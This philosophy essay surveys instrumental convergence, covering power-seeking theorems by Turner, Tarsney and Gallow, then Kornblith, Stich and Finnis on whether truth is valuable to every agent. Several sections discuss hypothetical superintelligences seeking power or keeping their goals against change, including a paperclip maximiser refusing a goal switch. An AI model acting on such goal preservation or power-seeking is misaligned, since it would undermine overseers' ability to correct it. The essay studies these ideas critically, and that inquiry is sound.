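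Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals. Most goals can still favour an option with less power. In a case from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one option has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the first is the best choice only one time in three. The same numbers arise for a traveller who wants to reach the best of three towns, and to get there as early as possible. A road north leads to a junction from which all three can be reached. A road east is quicker but leads to only two of them. If the value of each town is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. But the traveller should go north only if the best town is the one the road east doesn't reach, which happens one time in three.

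### Four senses of "more power"

Tarsney's proofs are more general. His agents can assign any utilities to final outcomes, and he calls an agent random if the distribution of its utilities meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no range of goals can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent.

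He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. One position can then give an agent more power than another in four senses. In his first four propositions, he states how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful position.

| Sense of "more power" | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers every lottery the other position does, and more | Above one half, but not certain |
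| Interiority: it also leaves room to improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| Inclusion after swapping some outcomes for others | At least one half |
| Interiority after swapping some outcomes for others | Above one half, but not certain |

Inclusion works because the stronger position offers an agent everything the weaker one does. Some agents will prefer one of the extra lotteries, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random. With interiority, every agent that cares about anything gains, because it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

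Swapping outcomes weakens the result. Suppose that going up gives the agent outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap X and Y, going down offers everything that going up does, plus another option. But agents that prefer X to Y will go up, agents that prefer Y to X will go down, and the two kinds are equally likely.

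Free information comes under inclusion, and in good cases under interiority, because an agent that has looked at the evidence can still do whatever it would have done without looking. In the earlier two-box example, an agent that doesn't use a test can give itself any chance of winning the prize from 40% to 60%. The test that is right 80% of the time widens this range to between 20% and 80%, so any agent that cares about the result will want to use it, including one that wants to lose. The 55% test doesn't change the range. Survival fits the same pattern if we assume that a living agent could bring about whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing.

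Tarsney admits that real options rarely fit this pattern, since nearly every choice rules something out. His fifth proposition shows that no way of ranking all possible positions by power would predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome (utility 0) and is equally happy with the rest (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome (utility 1) and cares nothing for the rest (utility 0) gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Swapping outcomes never turns one kind of agent into the other, so symmetry doesn't establish which kind is more common.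 A society choosing between building an archive and building a granary may well face this sort of choice.

Comparisons become easier near the top of the scale, where an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would like that much power, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little where many agents limit each other's power and seeking power means giving up a quiet life.

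### Random desires and real choices

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, to which Tarsney was partly replying, reached a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow separates the claim that something is valuable to have from the claim that it is worth pursuing, which Bostrom conflates. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He adds that if having something has no downside, calling it useful tells us very little, since birthday candles are useful in that sense too. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue them.

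Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the related question of what it means for something to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that it makes achieving the goal more likely than some alternative would. Whether it does so depends on the alternative. Studying a map of the station improves a traveller's chance of catching a train compared with standing still, but may reduce it compared with running for the platform. On another account, a means promotes a goal by fitting it in the right way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions that people draw from Bostrom's thesis.

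Gallow's own test uses an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia's utility for each complete way the world could be is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around a common average. Each of these worlds includes every detail, including which act Sia chose. So for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are more than two, each has a reasonable chance of being the best, and with four acts that chance is at least one in eight.

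Gallow finds three biases. If the utilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a risky act is an average over many worlds, so it tends to be middling and is seldom the highest. Sia also tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She should turn down the first prize unless it is her favourite, so she turns it down four times in five. Finally, in many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

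Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He suggests that becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose afterwards. A bias towards plans that lead to more choices doesn't guarantee caution. If Sia could either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and would face the same choice again each time she survived, she would prefer to play at least once under most random desires. In replies to critics of a draft, Gallow allowed that this bias can conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance, because plans that lead to more choices are also less predictable. He did not know which bias would be stronger in a given case.

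Much of the apparent disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow about knowledge comes from how they describe outcomes. Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and Sia can find out which without giving anything up before she chooses between two acts. If outcomes record only the state and the act, there are four of them. Looking then never lowers her expected utility, and it raises it for the half of all random desires under which the best act depends on the state. If outcomes also record whether she looked, there are eight. If their utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, she prefers to look about 58% of the time. The other 42% of cases include agents who would rather not know, like a reader who doesn't want to be told who the villain is.

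Neither description fits ordinary agents very well. People sometimes care whether they found something out, and the four outcomes leave that out. But Gallow's sampling makes having looked matter in itself to Sia as much as anything that results from it, and few people are like that.

### Agents that keep their own ends

Gallow's analysis supports keeping one's final goals more strongly than anything else on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can have either of two prizes, but would always choose the first if she let someone change her desires. If she keeps her present desires, she can choose the prize she prefers. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is comparing the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, so by the library calculation she keeps her desires two times in three.

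Agents that converge on the same means still differ in their final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and switching would normally mean fewer, so it declines. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful machine that wants to protect ecosystems threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> if the first machine adopts its goal. The first machine would then switch because that would result in more paperclips.

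Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent may be doing everything a goal requires until it abandons the goal, and afterwards no longer has that goal, so abandoning it isn't in itself instrumentally irrational. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them added that an agent that believes certain acts are wrong might have a reason not to become someone who would do them, but said this reason comes from a moral view that Bostrom's thesis doesn't assume.

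The timing argument works if rationality requires only that agents take the necessary means to their current goals. It is harder to defend if agents must maximize expected utility. Deciding to give up a goal is an act the agent performs while it still has the goal, and Häggström's machine can predict that this act will lead to fewer paperclips. An agent whose goal fades without any decision does not violate the expected-utility requirement by losing the goal.

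### Possible agents and actual ones

All these results use a measure over possible goals, which is a rule for how much each goal counts. The measure doesn't show how common each goal is among actual agents. Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every way of swapping rewards, but they acknowledge that some of the resulting goals may be more likely to occur than others. Designers, for example, usually try to give a machine a good goal. Tarsney also concedes that he has offered no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything close to random.

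Independent sampling is especially unrealistic. If worlds differ in only 100 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and a random draw gives each a utility unrelated to the rest. Almost none of the resulting goals can be described much more briefly than by listing every utility. Armstrong had to exclude such goals from the orthogonality thesis because no agent could store them. The goals of people, fish and sand-counters all ignore most differences between worlds, and together they make up a vanishingly small share of the goals covered by Gallow's measure.

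Gallow reasonably asks his critics which distribution they would use instead. They could give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. They could also count only goals that some natural process is likely to produce. Bostrom thinks evolved aliens would probably have motives related to food, injury, temperature or offspring, whereas a machine might have none of these. If so, evolved agents may share far more means than agents with random goals, but this would be a result of evolution rather than of agency itself.

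One part of the argument doesn't require a measure of how common different goals are. However rare its goals, an agent that maximizes expected utility and cares only about final outcomes is never worse off for being able to bring about more outcomes, as long as it can still bring about all those it could before.

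## Whether every set of desires commits an agent to truth

How many agents share a means depends on how we count goals. *Epistemic Normativity* (Kornblith, 1993) offers an argument that does not depend on how we count them and, if it works, applies to every agent that wants anything.

Kornblith wants to know why anyone should care about epistemic norms, the standards we use to call a belief justified or unjustified. It doesn't help to point out that "justified" is a term of approval. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, imagines a culture that values beliefs for agreeing with a venerated text. An outsider could learn to rank beliefs this way without caring at all about the ranking. Kornblith agrees that the meaning of a word can't give anyone a reason to care, and looks for the reason in what agents want. His argument has five steps:

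1. Every agent wants something.
2. To get what it wants, an agent has to compare the acts open to it. It works out what each would lead to, how much it values those results, and which act comes out best.
3. The comparison serves the agent's wants only if it is accurate. This takes true beliefs about the consequences, true beliefs about what the agent values, and correct arithmetic.
4. So every agent has a reason to want a mind that reliably produces true beliefs, whatever else it wants.
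5. So every agent has a reason to judge its ways of forming beliefs by how well they lead to truth, and to keep most of its other values out of that judgment.

The resulting norm is hypothetical, like Kant's advice to the physician and the poisoner, because it depends on the agent wanting something. Most hypothetical norms apply only to some agents. "If you want to catch the last train, find out when it leaves" doesn't apply to someone who is staying the night. Kornblith doubts that all people share a goal that could make such a norm universal, because people are too varied. Some people sincerely oppose even control over nature. His own norm begins "if you want anything", and every agent meets that condition, so it is universal as well as hypothetical.

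Kornblith accepts that things other than truth matter in a belief. A perfectly accurate mind would be useless if it took a week to decide whether to step out of the way of a bus. He also accepts that other reasons can outweigh epistemic ones, so a badly supported belief would be worth having if it secured world peace. He would welcome an argument that everyone ought to value truth for its own sake, but he doesn't see how to give one. He therefore concludes that truth is a universal instrumental value.

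### Truth under another mapping

Kornblith was answering Stephen Stich, who denies that most of us have any special reason to want true beliefs. Stich (1991) summarizes the case he made a year earlier in a book also titled *The Fragmentation of Reason*. He imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds form beliefs, including one change that would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich claims that most of us won't find this change especially tempting once we see what truth is.

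Stich assumes that beliefs are states of the brain. A brain state can be true or false only if something pairs it with a way the world could be. We do this with an intuitive mapping, which pairs the thought "the cat is on the mat" with a situation that involves a cat. We could instead use a mapping that swaps cats and dogs, and call the same thought "true*" if a dog is on the mat. Stich's own example is subtler. We count the thought "Thales drank water" as true if a certain ancient sage drank H<sub>2</sub>O. On a slightly different mapping, it is true* if he drank either H<sub>2</sub>O or XYZ, an imaginary substance just like water except in its chemistry.

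There are countless mappings of this kind, and Stich sees nothing special about ours, which he attributes largely to "cultural and historical accident". *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* (Labinaz, 2016) quotes a passage from the book in which Stich adds biology as a possible source. He writes there that people who value true beliefs for their own sake are making "a profoundly conservative choice". Stich told his critics that what matters about our standards for judging beliefs is that they are idiosyncratic, whether or not anyone uses different ones, so the charge doesn't depend on data about how cultures differ.

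This is a serious challenge to valuing truth for its own sake, but Kornblith's argument only requires truth to be useful. He says in a note that he can't do justice to the argument about mappings. Loewer (1993) replies to it in *The Value of Truth* that what counts as money also depends on people's attitudes, and nobody concludes that money has no value. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) adds that a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are better ones, so truth could be useful even if some rival served us better.

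The same paper nevertheless uses Stich's alternatives to argue that truth isn't what makes true beliefs useful. Suppose one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue, and another is fragile and yellow. The blue hammers drive nails better because they are sturdy, and their colour makes no difference. True beliefs might likewise work well because of some other property that usually accompanies truth. If so, Kornblith's agent is wrong about what it needs, but it may still want mostly the same beliefs, since the paper allows that many useful beliefs, perhaps most, are true.

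Another reply, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that Stich's argument would equally show that we needn't care whether our desires come true. Stich answered that he had tried and failed to work out this objection. Part of it seems to succeed, though, because desires need a mapping too. Suppose we swap cats and dogs when we interpret an agent's beliefs but not its desires. If it wants to feed the cat and has only true* beliefs, it will put the bowl down wherever the dog is. If we swap them in its desires as well, true* beliefs are the ones that help it get what it wants*. Whichever mapping determines what an agent wants also determines which beliefs will help, so Kornblith doesn't have to show that our mapping is special.

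Stich also thinks there could be minds so unlike ours that our mapping doesn't apply to their inner states. These states would be neither true nor false, but they might still guide behaviour extremely well. If agents are by definition beings with beliefs, such a mind is no counterexample to Kornblith, because it doesn't belong to an agent. But then Kornblith's conclusion doesn't cover every intelligent being.

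### A true belief that costs a life

Stich also argues that truth can be less useful than the alternatives even by ordinary standards. Harry has a true belief about when his morning flight leaves. He catches it, it crashes, and he dies. If he had falsely believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and survived. We can define a mapping that swaps the two departure times and changes nothing else. Harry would have been better off with beliefs that were true on that mapping.

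Loewer replies that Harry's true belief was a good gamble that turned out badly. A bet that wins $1,000 unless someone draws an ace from a pack of cards is still a good bet even if an ace comes up. To make the comparison exact, he supposes that Harry's flight leaves at either eight or nine, and that Harry must leave home at seven to catch the earlier one. The table shows Harry's probabilities and how much he values each result.

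| | Flight at eight, crashes | Flight at eight, safe | Flight at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Leaves home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

If Harry doesn't find out when his flight leaves, he should leave at seven, for an expected utility of 9.9. If he finds out, he will leave at seven for the earlier flight (utility 9.8 on average) and at eight for the later one (utility 11), so he can expect 10.4. If he always believes the wrong time, he will miss the earlier flight (utility 8) and get up needlessly early for the later one (utility 10), for an average of 9. So, judged by his own desires, Harry does best when he knows the truth and worst when he always believes the wrong time.

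Harry would do even better if he believed whatever would lead him to the best result in the actual circumstances. But he can't adopt that policy without learning which flight will crash. As Loewer notes, if Harry learned that swapped beliefs were the better policy, he would in effect have learned another truth, that the eight o'clock plane was going to crash.

Like the theorem about free evidence, this calculation uses the agent's own probabilities. Harry thinks that one in fifty flights like the eight o'clock crashes. If more than three in ten really did, and he still thought it was one in fifty, swapped beliefs would serve him better than true ones. Loewer accepts that such a world is possible. He thinks we don't live in one because people who check accurate timetables catch more trains, and because creatures that were usually in Harry's position wouldn't have survived long enough to invent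 aeroplanes. These reasons are empirical and don't apply to every possible agent.

### Two minds choose a toaster

Stich proposes that we judge ways of forming beliefs by how well they bring about whatever we value for its own sake, such as health, happiness or our children's welfare. Kornblith argues that this defeats itself, using the example of someone who cares only about happiness and is choosing between two toasters. If she forms her beliefs in a way that aims at truth, she will learn which toaster will make her happier. If she forms them in a way that aims at happiness, she will believe whatever she would be happiest to believe about the toasters, and so may buy the wrong one.

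Berker (2011) calls this argument baffling in a seminar handout, *The Value of True Belief*. If happiness is all that matters, and one of the minds always forms the belief that leads to the most happiness, then by definition the other can't do better. A belief about toasters affects our happiness partly through what we buy, and a mind that aims at happiness will take this into account.

Suppose that toast from toaster A would bring us 10 units of happiness and toast from toaster B only 6, and that we will buy whichever toaster we believe makes better toast. A cousin designed B, so we would also enjoy believing that B is better. The truth-seeking mind believes A is better and gets 10 units. If the pleasure of believing in B is worth 2 units, that belief brings 8 units including the toast, so the happiness-seeking mind also believes A is better. If the pleasure is worth 5, believing in B brings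 11, so the happiness-seeking mind adopts the false belief and ends up happier than the truth-seeking one. Kornblith's criticism applies only to a third kind of mind, which considers the pleasure of the belief but not the happiness from the toast. When that pleasure is worth 2 units, this mind buys B and gets 8 units instead of 10.

In this example, the happiness-seeking mind has the remarkable ability to always pick the belief with the best effects. It can do this reliably only if something registers that A makes better toast, even if that information never becomes a belief. An unconscious process might register it, or natural selection may have done so in advance. The genie in Stich's thought experiment has a similar role, because he tells us what each change to our minds would lead to. His offers would be no use to us if what he told us were false.

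McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, traces the problem to Kornblith's assumption that a mind designed to promote what we value would have mostly false beliefs, and sees no reason for a defender of Stich to grant it. False beliefs about steep drops and oncoming cars rarely help anyone, so such a mind would have true beliefs about them. It might be wrong only where false beliefs are useful, perhaps about politics, religion or its own merits. Berker mentions evidence that most people think they are better than average at driving and in other ways, and suggests they may think so because such beliefs are useful.

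Berker's other example is an animal that hears a rustle in the undergrowth. Suppose one rustle in twenty is a predator, and the animal loses 1 unit by running away and 100 by staying when there is a predator. An animal that believes "predator" at every rustle and runs is wrong 95% of the time and loses 1 unit per rustle. An animal that never believes "predator" and stays is right 95% of the time but loses 5 units per rustle on average. If an animal can only believe or disbelieve, it is better off with the belief that is usually false. An animal that can believe there is a one in twenty chance of a predator will also run, and its belief will be accurate. Kornblith's argument therefore works better for agents whose beliefs come in degrees, and he says in a note that accurate probabilities would do as well as truths.

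### Reasons to care and reasons to believe

McGrath thinks that Kornblith conflates the question of why we should care whether our beliefs are generally true with the question of why a particular piece of evidence is a reason for or against a particular belief.

He thinks the argument partly answers the question about caring. We do have a reason to want true beliefs, since they help us get what we want. But Kornblith hasn't shown that this reason is stronger than our reason to want a mind that is accurate where accuracy is useful and holds comforting beliefs elsewhere. Kornblith could reply that nobody can have such a mind, because wishful thinking would spread to the beliefs that matter. McGrath says settling this would take empirical evidence. If so, the answer might differ between species. A mind that could keep wishful thinking from spreading could have less reason to care about truth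 in general than a human being does.

The argument is much weaker on the question about evidence. McGrath imagines that he believes his cat is outside. His wife then mentions that the cat is asleep on the bookshelf, and he turns and sees it there. He now has a very strong reason to give up his belief. Someone might say that this reason comes from his general reason to have true beliefs, just as a good policy gives us a reason to follow it on each occasion.

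To test this, McGrath considers seat belts. Wearing one whenever the car moves is a good policy, and it gives him some reason to buckle up even when he is only moving his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside. But the reason is weak, and a little discomfort might outweigh it. On the motorway from Philadelphia to New York, he has a strong reason to wear one because of the danger, regardless of any habit. Similarly, the sight of the cat counts against his belief because of what it shows about where the cat is, and would do so even if he had nothing to gain from being right. McGrath concludes that evidence doesn't get its force from the general benefits of having true beliefs.

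If he is right, an agent that sees the cat and still believes it is outside is making a mistake that Kornblith's argument can't explain. There may then be standards for belief that apply to every believer, whatever it wants. But they would cover only what the agent should believe about the cat given what it has seen, not whether it should go and look.

Kornblith also assumes that wanting something gives an agent a reason to pursue it. McGrath notes that many moral philosophers now doubt this, and cites Warren Quinn's example of a man whose urge to turn on every radio he sees doesn't obviously give him a reason to do so. McGrath suggests starting instead from aims that an agent has reason to have. This would make the argument less vulnerable, but it would then cover only agents that have reason to aim at something, and Kornblith would need to show that all agents do.

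### Truths with no bearing on what the agent wants

Even if the argument succeeds, it may apply only to useful truths. Berker imagines someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard. It is hard to see how this person would benefit from a true belief about the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Loewer concedes that his argument covers only beliefs about the facts that an agent's decisions depend on.

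A defender of Kornblith can reply that beliefs are connected, and that almost any of them might be a premise in working out what to do. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* describes someone who correctly believes that aspirin will cure a headache but takes a sugar pill, because a prankster has refilled the aspirin bottle. The prankster's habits turn out to be relevant, though they might have seemed to have nothing to do with headaches. Such cases give an agent good reason to be curious about its surroundings, but they give an agent who wants to count grass much weaker reason to study infinite sets.

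Kornblith's conclusion is about whole minds rather than single beliefs, which might also help his argument. The grass-counter needs reliable ways of forming beliefs, and these might also give it true beliefs about set theory if it applied them there. But this doesn't give it a reason to think about set theory.

Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, shows that we apply epistemic standards even to questions that nobody needs to answer. If someone carelessly counts the specks of dust on a desk and concludes that there are eighteen, we can criticize the belief as little better than a guess, even though the number doesn't matter to anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether a true belief on such a topic has any value. According to Grimm, Michael Lynch thinks that it always has some, though other concerns usually outweigh it, while Alvin Goldman and William Alston find value only in truths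 on topics that interest us or matter to us.

Kornblith's argument can't support Lynch's view, because it makes the value of truth depend on what the agent wants. Goldman and Alston's view is closer to Kornblith's, but it also covers topics that people are merely curious about. The grass-counter is curious only about grass, so it should keep counting rather than spend an hour reading a proof about infinite sets.

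## Whether denying that knowledge is good refutes itself

Kornblith's argument from desire gives agents a reason to want truths only as a means to something else. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2011, first published in 1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis makes the stronger claim that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. He thinks this claim cannot be proved and does not need to be, but he argues that anyone who seriously denies it is thereby committed to contradictory beliefs.

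### Knowledge as a basic good

Finnis counts knowledge as one of seven basic goods, along with life, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. A basic good is worth having for its own sake, and its worth doesn't derive from anything else. He means knowledge that people want out of curiosity, such as a railway enthusiast's knowledge of old timetables.

By calling knowledge a value, Finnis means only that "I wanted to find out" makes sense of what someone did, even if doing it then was unreasonable. He doesn't think that knowledge outranks other goods or that everyone has a duty to pursue it. Nor does he think that every truth is equally worth knowing, and his example of one that matters little is how much ink went into a copy of his book.

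Hume explained the love of truth as a fact about human nature. Finnis thinks that people who value knowledge want it because they see that it is good, not the other way around. He accepts that no value follows from facts alone, so rather than argue from human curiosity, he holds that the value of knowledge is self-evident. Someone who has asked questions and found answers can grasp it without inferring it from anything, though a newborn baby can't. He compares it to principles of inquiry, such as preferring simple theories that predict well, which we can't prove but rely on to prove other things.

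This leaves little to say to someone who doesn't find it obvious that knowledge is good. *Justification in Finnis' Natural Law Theory* (2000) discusses William Wilcox's example of a man who counts the leaves on a tree. We understand him if he is trying to win a bet, but if he only wants to know the number, we may still wonder why. A defender can answer that such trivia isn't what Finnis means by knowledge. But then we need reasons for separating trivia from knowledge, and we can't get them by appealing to self-evidence.

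In *The Conceptions of Self-Evidence in the Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law*, Lee (2020) objects that Finnis moves between two incompatible conceptions of self-evidence, one medieval and one from modern mathematics. Finnis notes that modern geometers choose axioms for the theorems that follow from them, not because the axioms are obvious. If the value of knowledge were an axiom of that sort, another thinker could start from different axioms without making a mistake.

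### Three ways for a claim to defeat itself

Finnis adds an argument from self-refutation for only one of the seven goods, knowledge. He takes his analysis of self-refutation from a 1964 paper by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, a sceptic about objective values. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* (Brandon, 1982) explains Mackie's three main kinds of self-refutation.

| Kind | Example | What goes wrong | What could still be true |
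|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "I know that I know nothing" | If I knew it, I would know something | I know nothing, including this |
| Pragmatic | Someone sings "I am not singing" | The singing makes the words false | The same words in writing |
| Operational | Someone asserts "I do not exist" | Asserting it in any form makes it false | Someone else's statement, after the speaker's death, that the speaker does not exist |

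Finnis uses the operational kind of self-refutation. Suppose that every assertion commits the speaker to some claim E. Then asserting "not E" also commits the speaker to E, so nobody can coherently assert "not E". "I exist" is a claim of this sort. Finnis needs to show that "I believe truth is worth pursuing" is one too.

Even a successful argument of this kind doesn't show that the view it targets is false. Finnis writes that operationally self-refuting propositions are inevitably false, but Brandon points out that this holds only when someone asserts them. Descartes could never coherently assert that he wasn't thinking, yet he isn't thinking now, and we can say so. Coady (2025), in *Mackie and Boyle on Self-Refutation*, agrees that a proposition may be possible even if a statement of it is always false, but adds that these arguments can still be useful in a debate because they show that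 an opponent's view can't be coherently asserted.

### The argument

Here is the argument, slightly simplified:

1. A sceptic seriously asserts that truth is not worth pursuing or knowing.
2. Anyone who seriously asserts something believes it.
3. They also believe that it is worth asserting.
4. They believe that it is worth asserting because it is true.
5. So they believe that truth is worth pursuing or knowing.
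6. By step 2, the sceptic also believes that truth is not worth pursuing or knowing.
7. So the sceptic has contradictory beliefs.

Finnis intends this to show that arguments against the value of knowledge are self-defeating, and so to persuade sceptics to give up their doubts. He is clear that it doesn't prove that knowledge is good. Matthew Kramer's *What Good is Truth?* (1992), a critique of the argument, likewise describes it as excluding sceptics from the debate without establishing that knowledge is good.

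Finnis later replied to Kramer that such arguments get their force from facts that speakers create by speaking but overlook. When someone says "I do not exist", the overlooked fact is that the speaker exists, which makes the statement false. But a sceptic who denies that knowledge is good reveals, at most, a belief that truth is worth pursuing, and that belief could be mistaken. Similarly, someone who spends a train journey explaining that conversation on trains is a waste of time is inconsistent, but may be right about conversation.

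Steps 2 and 3 are fairly secure. Liars and actors aren't counterexamples, because when they say things they don't believe, they aren't making serious assertions. Brandon accepts step 3 because it is odd to assert something and add that it isn't worth asserting. He is also willing to grant step 4, but notes that in Finnis's original version step 5 is a separate premise, which the earlier steps do nothing to prove.

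### Speakers with another purpose

People often speak for reasons that have little to do with truth. A barrister may be paid to argue that truth is worthless. *What Good is Truth?* quotes Shakespeare's thief Autolycus, who says he isn't naturally honest but sometimes is by chance. If such speakers don't care whether what they say is true, saying it doesn't commit them to valuing truth.

Finnis can answer that his argument covers only assertions that speakers intend as serious contributions to rational discussion. This is fair, since a barrister who is indifferent to the answer isn't a sceptic he needs to refute. But Brandon warns against building too much into "serious". If it means, by definition, that the speaker values truth in general, the conclusion is trivial, and we have no reason to think sceptics make such assertions.

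A sincere sceptic is harder to answer. Suppose a teacher concludes that knowledge is worth having only for what people can do with it, and she tells her students this so that they won't waste their youth in libraries. She cares whether it is true, because false advice would harm them. But she values its truth as a means to their welfare, so she doesn't contradict herself. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße, 2013) defends a similar position, that true beliefs can be useful although truth has no value as an end.

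Finnis's best reply may be to ask how the sceptic became interested in the question. A philosopher who has nothing to gain from the answer, and works on it for years just to get it right, has treated at least one truth as an end. This reply works against the philosopher but not against the teacher, who holds the same view, so the view itself can't be self-refuting.

*Justification in Finnis' Natural Law Theory* describes another possible opponent, who thinks that oblivion would have been better than reaching any conclusion. This person could regret learning that knowledge isn't good and still tell others as a warning. The article suggests on Finnis's behalf that complete oblivion isn't an option for human beings, and that since we already know a little, we would do better to know everything than to stop where we are. But knowing a little doesn't always make it better to know more, since a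 patient who knows that a test result has arrived may still prefer not to read it.

### From one truth to truth in general

Brandon's main objection is to step 5. "Truth is worth pursuing" hides a quantifier, which is a word such as "some" or "all" that tells us how many things a claim covers. Let $W(p)$ mean that it is worth knowing whether $p$ is true. A serious assertion commits the speaker to

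$$\exists p\; W(p),$$

which says that at least one truth is worth knowing. So nobody can coherently assert that no truth is worth knowing. As Brandon reads him, Finnis wants the much stronger claim

$$\forall p\; W(p),$$

which says that every truth is worth knowing, though not necessarily to the same degree. To deny this, a sceptic only has to say that some truth isn't worth knowing, and that is easy to say without contradiction. Someone who tells a friend that it isn't worth knowing how many specks of dust are on a desk thinks that this piece of advice is worth hearing. They aren't committed to caring about the number of specks. A sceptic could even say that only one thing is worth knowing, namely that nothing else is.

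Brandon allows that concern for one claim might extend to others that entail it or follow from it. For example, a speaker who cares whether a bridge is safe should also care whether its cables are sound. But these connections are unlikely to cover every truth.

Finnis's best answer uses a more careful version of his claim, which Brandon quotes from a 1977 essay: for any proposition, it is better to believe it when it is true than to believe it when it is false or disbelieve it when it is true. This doesn't require anyone to seek out trivial knowledge, such as by counting dust. Finnis could then ask why the sceptic wants to be right about the value of truth. If the only reason is that being right is better than being wrong, the same reason applies to every other subject.

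Few speakers have only that reason, though. A warning that the house is on fire is worth shouting only if it's true, but its truth isn't enough, since someone who shouts it wouldn't bother to shout an equally true remark about dust.

The careful version also doesn't cover having no opinion. It ranks true beliefs above false ones, so it is a standard for the beliefs an agent already has, much like the standard for the fish's beliefs about food. An agent that counts grass and has never thought about infinite sets has no false belief about them to correct. Finnis also thinks ignorance is bad in itself, but someone can accept his ranking of true beliefs above false ones without accepting this.

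### Agents that assert nothing

Finnis concedes that a sceptic can avoid incoherence by asserting nothing, though he adds that rationality requires more than coherence. He also applies the argument to private thought, so a sceptic who silently concludes that knowledge isn't good is in the same position as one who says it aloud. The steps about worth are less plausible for thoughts than for speech, because a person can notice that a wall is beige without considering this worth noticing. Finnis can reply that he means judgments the thinker has taken some trouble to reach through reflection.

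The sand-counter, which wants facts only for the sake of its count, may never reflect on the value of truth. Finnis can correctly say that such an agent has raised no objection for him to refute. But this doesn't give the sand-counter a reason to want knowledge for its own sake, and the positive case for knowledge still depends on the claim that its value is self-evident.

That case is hard to extend beyond human beings. Finnis presents knowledge as a good for the human person, and in a postscript to the 2011 edition he connects what is good for a being with its nature. Knowledge might therefore not be a basic good for a being with a different nature. He also says that we can see the value of truth only after we have felt the urge to ask questions. An intelligent creature born with all the information it needed might never feel that urge.

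The argument from self-refutation is easier to extend, because none of its steps is specific to humans. Any being that makes serious assertions would be incoherent if it asserted that no truth is worth knowing, even as a means. This result is universal but weak, and Brandon remarks that in practice nobody has ever denied that some truths matter. The being might care about very few truths, and only because they are useful. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that plans and acts but never makes general claims. To include such an agent, we would have to start from action instead of assertion, as constitutivists do when they try to derive norms from what it is to be an agent.

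## Whether agency itself requires certain values

If constitutivists are right that some norms or reasons follow from what it is to be an agent, those norms or reasons apply to every agent, whatever it wants and whether or not it asserts anything.

### Standards that come with a kind

Some kinds of things have a built-in standard for judging their members. Smith (2018) gives the example of a heart in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*. A heart is an organ whose function is to pump enough blood around the body, so anyone who understands what a heart is can rank hearts from best to worst. A doctor who calls a heart defective is applying this standard and needs no further view about what hearts ought to do.

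Activities can have internal standards too. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, borrows several examples from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A good tennis player reliably wins, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. Pebbles and clouds have no such standard, since one pebble can't be better than another at being a pebble. We can judge burglars by this standard without approving of burglary, and it is no guide for people who don't want to burgle.

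Smith thinks agents are a kind with a standard of this sort. One agent is better than another, as an agent, if it can know the world and satisfy its desires more fully and reliably. An ideal agent would have both capacities to the highest degree, so it could know the world, whatever it was like, and satisfy its desires, whatever they were.

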